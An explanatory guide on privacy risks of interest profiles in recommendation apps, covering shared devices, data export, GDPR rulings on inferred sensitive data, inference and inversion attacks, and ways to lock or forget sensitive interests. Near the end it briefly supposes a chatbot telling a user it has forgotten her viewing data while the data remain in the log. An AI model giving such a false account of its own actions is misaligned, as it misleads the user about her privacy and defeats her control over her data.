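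The most common risk is a shared device. Ana's brother, for example, uses her account on the tablet she leaves on the kitchen table. Labels on posts are riskier than a profile page because people can see them without looking for them. A label like Instagram's "From Running" reveals little, but a stranger in the next seat on a train could read one that names a medical treatment. Instagram also lets people share their interests to their Story, where friends and followers can see them. Any app with such a feature should have users choose each tag they share, since the list may have changed since they last checked it.

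A list of removed topics needs the same protection. If Ana's brother removes "sports betting" because he is trying to stop gambling, the app has to remember the removal to enforce it. A page headed "Topics you removed" could then reveal his problem more plainly than his viewing did.

The next risk is that someone else obtains a copy of the profile. A person who has stolen Ana's password may be able to download her data, so the app should ask for a second proof of identity, notify her and wait a day before releasing the file. A court might also order the company to hand over her profile, for example in a custody dispute. "Interested in alcohol recovery" looks like an established fact, though it may rest on three clips, so the stored tag should include its source, such as "inferred from 3 clips" or "added by the user". The company should also delete old versions of the profile, because it needs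 only the current one to make recommendations and an archive would show the month each interest began.

### Taking a profile to another service

Radlinski and colleagues hoped that people could take a written profile from one service to another. EU law only partly supports this. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people move data they have provided to a company, and European regulators' guidance counts viewing history as provided data but excludes what the company inferred from it. A company can still choose to export the tags it inferred.

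A tag that is harmless on its own may be revealing when combined with data from other services. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) warns that a language model working across several services could infer things a person never disclosed, or combine sensitive information in ways that no single platform could before. Suppose a recipe app lists "alcohol-free drinks", a calendar shows a meeting every Thursday evening, and a map shows regular trips to a church hall. Together they suggest that the person attends a recovery group, which would be hard to infer from any one of them.

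The paper proposes keeping readable sentences alongside structured fields for scope, time, confidence, source and policy limits. Ana's "Italian cooking" entry might then be labelled "stated by the user, for recipe services only, until June". These fields make her wishes clear, but they cannot stop a careless or dishonest recipient from ignoring them. A safer export leaves out sensitive tags unless she adds them one by one.

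### Reasons that expose other people

A reason shown to Ana can also reveal something about someone else. Suppose likes are private in her app, and she follows two accounts about living with alcoholism, Bea's and Carlo's. Under a clip about relapse she reads, "Liked by one of the two accounts you follow on this topic". From this alone, she has a 50% chance of guessing which one. But Carlo has told her that he didn't like the clip, so she now knows that Bea did, even though the reason named nobody.

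A minimum group size reduces this risk. The app gives such a reason only if enough people could be the one it refers to. If exactly one of n accounts liked the clip, and the reader can rule out r of the others, then

chance that a particular remaining account liked it = 1 ÷ (n − r)

assuming the remaining accounts are equally likely.

| Accounts in the group | None ruled out | One ruled out | Three ruled out |
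|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | – |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 5.3% | 5.9% |

With a minimum group size of 20, the app can't use the line about Bea and Carlo. If Ana follows at least 20 accounts, it could write "Liked by someone you follow", which leaves out the topic, or it could write "Popular with people who watch recovery stories", which leaves out her connection to the person. Both are vaguer, and this mainly affects people with unusual interests. Someone who paints lichens in watercolour may never get a precise reason of this kind, because the group has to be large enough, as it nearly always is for people who watch cooking videos.

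A large group does not by itself protect its members' privacy. "All 20 accounts you follow on this topic liked this" exposes every one of them, so the app also has to avoid reasons that apply to nearly everyone in the group. A change in a count can also reveal what one person liked. If a line changes from "Liked by 20 accounts you follow" to "Liked by 21" just after Ana follows Bea, Ana can guess that Bea liked the item. Rounding the counts and updating them weekly makes this harder. Someone could also create 19 idle accounts and follow them along with Bea, so that any activity in the group of 20 must be Bea's. For a topic such as alcoholism, the app should not give reasons based on what identifiable contacts did.

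Reasons based on the user's own history, like those from PRINCE, avoid most of these problems. But if few people have watched the video that connects Ana's history to the recommended clip, the minimum should apply to that video's viewers too.

### What recommendations leak on their own

Recommendations can reveal private behaviour even without a profile. In 2011, Joseph Calandrino and colleagues inferred individual customers' transactions from changes in public recommendations, such as lists of related products. Suppose someone knows from Ana's reviews that she owns five obscure books. If the same new title moves up the "related" lists of all five in one week, she has probably bought it. Obscure items reveal more because a single purchase has a larger effect on their lists.

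Explanations can also leak personal data. Reza Shokri and colleagues showed in 2021 that some explanations of a model's predictions help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Explanations that quote influential training examples can reveal the records themselves. An app that explains a clip with "a viewer like you also watched these four videos" risks exposing part of that viewer's record, even if it leaves out the name.

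Language models have made such guesses easier. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) shows that off-the-shelf models can infer people's private attributes from the advertisements they see on a platform. People don't have to post or upload anything, because the platform's choice of advertisements already reflects what it has inferred about them. A feed of recommended clips may be just as revealing, so someone who photographs a few screens of Ana's feed might learn about her treatment even if her profile is locked.

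A written profile also gives attackers a new target. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) studies inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct a model's input from its output. If the app gives a language model Ana's profile and asks for recommendations, an attacker could try to recover the profile from the output. The probabilities behind each word of the output give an attacker far more information than the finished list alone, so the company should keep them private. It should also leave out of the prompt any sensitive sentence the recommendation doesn't need.

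### When an inference counts as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data that reveal certain facts about people, including their political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The law would protect Ana much less if it covered only data that state such facts directly.

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-184/20 that publishing data that can indirectly reveal a sensitive fact about someone counts as processing sensitive data. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests and published much of this online, including their partners' names. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce from it the sexual orientation of the person declaring it. By the same reasoning, the tag "coming-out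 stories" in a user's profile could be sensitive even though it doesn't state the user's orientation.

A year later, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. The company behind Ana's app therefore can't defend itself by arguing that it never meant to detect fertility treatment, or that it guessed wrongly. The prohibition also covers information about other people, so it can apply if Ana watches clips about a friend's illness.

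Under the same judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set unless an exception applies, even if only one item is sensitive. A viewing log could easily be such a set, so builders have a legal reason to sort videos by topic before recording who watched them.

A company also can't assume that people have made their behaviour public. Under the ruling, reproduced on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), merely visiting a site doesn't make the visit public. Tapping "Like" makes the resulting data public only if the person explicitly chose beforehand to let an unlimited number of people see it, so Bea's private like doesn't qualify.

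Later cases show that the Court requires little certainty to treat data as health data, but that its broad reading has limits. In 2024, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer, as Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* explains. The latest ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-474/24* (2026), concerns Austrian athletes whose doping bans were published online. The Court held that the name of a banned substance is generally not enough to reveal an athlete's health, but can become health data when other information about the athlete lets people deduce a medical condition.

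None of these rulings concerned a recommender's interest tags, so it is uncertain how far they apply to Ana's app. One clip about fertility treatment probably reveals as little as the name of one substance. Thirty such clips, along with others about hormone injections and baby names, look more like the combination the Court described. A tag that names the treatment is even harder to defend without explicit consent, because the company has made the deduction itself.

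Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data* explains that, under British guidance, the test is whether a company intends to infer a sensitive fact or plans to treat someone differently because of it. An app that had never tried to detect fertility treatment would have a better defence in the UK than in the EU. But a feed that shows Ana more fertility clips because it has inferred her treatment arguably treats her differently.

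The European Commission considered narrowing the EU's rule on sensitive data but dropped the change from its proposed GDPR amendments, according to *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025). The proposal still included an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems when removing them would take disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026) objected that this exception would weaken protection for inferred data as well as explicit data. It could matter a great deal for embeddings, because a company could argue that it can't remove one sensitive interest from a trained network.

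### The problem with hiding the tag

The easiest response is to leave "fertility treatment" out of the profile and change nothing else. Ana's partner will no longer see it there, but Ana's embedding still reflects the thirty clips, and the app keeps recommending more. The profile is no longer faithful, because it omits an interest that strongly influences her feed. Hiding the tag also prevents her from deleting it.

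If the app hides the tag, it can't tell Ana the real reason she got a clip about hormone injections. When she asks, it can either give no reason or mislead her with a false one, such as "because you like healthy cooking". Hiding the tag also does little for the company's legal position, since the Court's test depends on what the data can reveal rather than on what the company displays. Ana may even find the hidden tag in the copy of her data that she can request.

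According to Guo and colleagues, Meta's CLEAR system checks each distinct interest phrase for sensitivity once and reuses the result for everyone with that interest. The shared record contains no information about who they are. This design is good for privacy because the system classifies phrases instead of people. Sharing the annotations also removes about 98% of annotation requests.

Meta applies the same checks to the interests it infers and the interests people type in. If a typed interest fails, the editor shows an error. This prevents people from adding topics that Meta's policies forbid, but it could also stop someone from following a sensitive subject. Builders who copy this design should exempt requests to see less of a subject, such as "no more miscarriage videos".

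Checking phrases one at a time can miss what several reveal together. "Nursery paint", "loose summer dresses" and "low-mercury fish" might each pass, but together they suggest a pregnancy. Rejecting a phrase keeps it out of the readable profile but doesn't by itself remove the viewing data behind it from Meta's ordinary recommender.

### Four ways to handle a sensitive interest

The table compares hiding the tag with three alternatives. "Behind a lock" means Ana has to enter a code or use her fingerprint to see the tag.

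| Response | Someone holding Ana's phone | Someone with the company's data | Is the profile faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the tag | May guess from the clips | Can still find the interest | No |
| Show it behind a lock | May guess from the clips | Can still find the interest | Yes |
| Stop using the interest | Sees no sign of it once the feed has changed | Finds nothing if the company deletes the viewing too | Yes |
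| Keep the profile on the device | Needs a lock to be kept out | Finds no profile, but perhaps a record of videos played | Yes, if Ana can read it |

Locking sensitive profile entries is better than hiding them because users can still inspect and correct everything. The app should show everybody the same locked section, even if it is empty, because a section that appears only for people with sensitive interests would reveal that they have them. A partner could still pressure a user into opening the lock, so users also need a quick way to erase an entry permanently.

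Ana is better protected if the system stops using an interest, but this is harder to do completely. When Öncel and colleagues tested removing a concept from a written profile, they had a language model delete implicit references as well as explicit ones. Deleting the word "kosher" achieves little if the profile still says that someone cooks without pork or shellfish and bakes challah on Fridays. Their system can also use an embedding of a person's past behaviour instead of the text, which could bring back an interest that Ana had removed.

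The app should therefore exclude the thirty clips from everything it computes about Ana, including her embedding, and then check her feed. Suppose fertility clips make up 0.2% of the feed in a similar account that never watched any. If the app has stopped using the interest, the share in Ana's feed should fall to about the same level. A share of 2% means that the app is still inferring the interest from other data, perhaps her clips about hormones or baby names. The more of these clips the app excludes, the more she also loses ordinary recommendations, such as those for healthy cooking.

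With a share of zero, the app would instead filter the topic out, and to do that it would have to remember that Ana asked. She may well want this after a failed treatment, even though the instruction itself is sensitive. The app should offer "Forget that I watched this" and "Never show me this" as separate choices and explain that the second requires it to keep a record.

Keeping the profile on Ana's phone protects it from a breach at the company and from a court order addressed to the company. But if the phone requests only fertility clips, the request reveals her interest, so the phone has to download descriptions of a broad selection of clips and rank them itself using the profile. If one clip in 500 is about fertility treatment, the phone needs about 5,000 descriptions to find ten, or 5 megabytes at one kilobyte each. That is acceptable once a day on a home connection but not every time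 she refreshes the feed. The company still learns which videos she plays if it streams them from its own servers.

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that people could state such wishes in ordinary language, including which data should stay local and what the system should forget after making a recommendation. That would be easier than using a page of switches, but the app has to actually enforce each request or delete the data. If a chatbot tells Ana it has forgotten her fertility clips but they remain in the log, she will stop looking for the setting that would have removed them.

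The best default is to ignore viewing on sensitive topics when building profiles. This means labelling the videos instead of the viewers, much as CLEAR labels phrases. People who want recommendations on such a topic, for example after a diagnosis, can add it themselves and give explicit consent. The app should keep that declared interest behind the lock, or on the device if the company can afford it. The drawback is that some people won't think to ask for videos that would have helped them. Search can meet some of that need without adding anything to their profiles.

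### A checklist before release

1. Mark the tags that state or suggest health, sexuality, religion or politics, and apply the same rules to inferred and typed interests.
2. Give a language model the visible profiles of volunteers who have agreed to the test, and ask it to guess sensitive facts. If it often guesses correctly from harmless-looking tags, find out which combinations gave the facts away.
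3. Put the profile, the list of removed topics and the download button behind a lock, and show the same locked section to everyone.
4. Keep sensitive topics off the labels that appear on posts. If the true reason is too private for the screen, show it behind the lock and never replace it with a false one.
5. Set a minimum group size for reasons that involve other people. Test it with a group that contains one real person and 19 idle accounts, and with a group in which everyone liked the clip.
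6. After a user asks the app to forget an interest, compare the feed with that of a similar account that never had it, on the same day and again after 28 days.
7. Check that deleting a tag also deletes it from old profile versions, and set a date by which it will disappear from backups.
8. Have users choose each tag they export or share, with sensitive ones switched off by default.
9. Record explicit consent for each sensitive interest a user adds, and make withdrawing it as easy as giving it.
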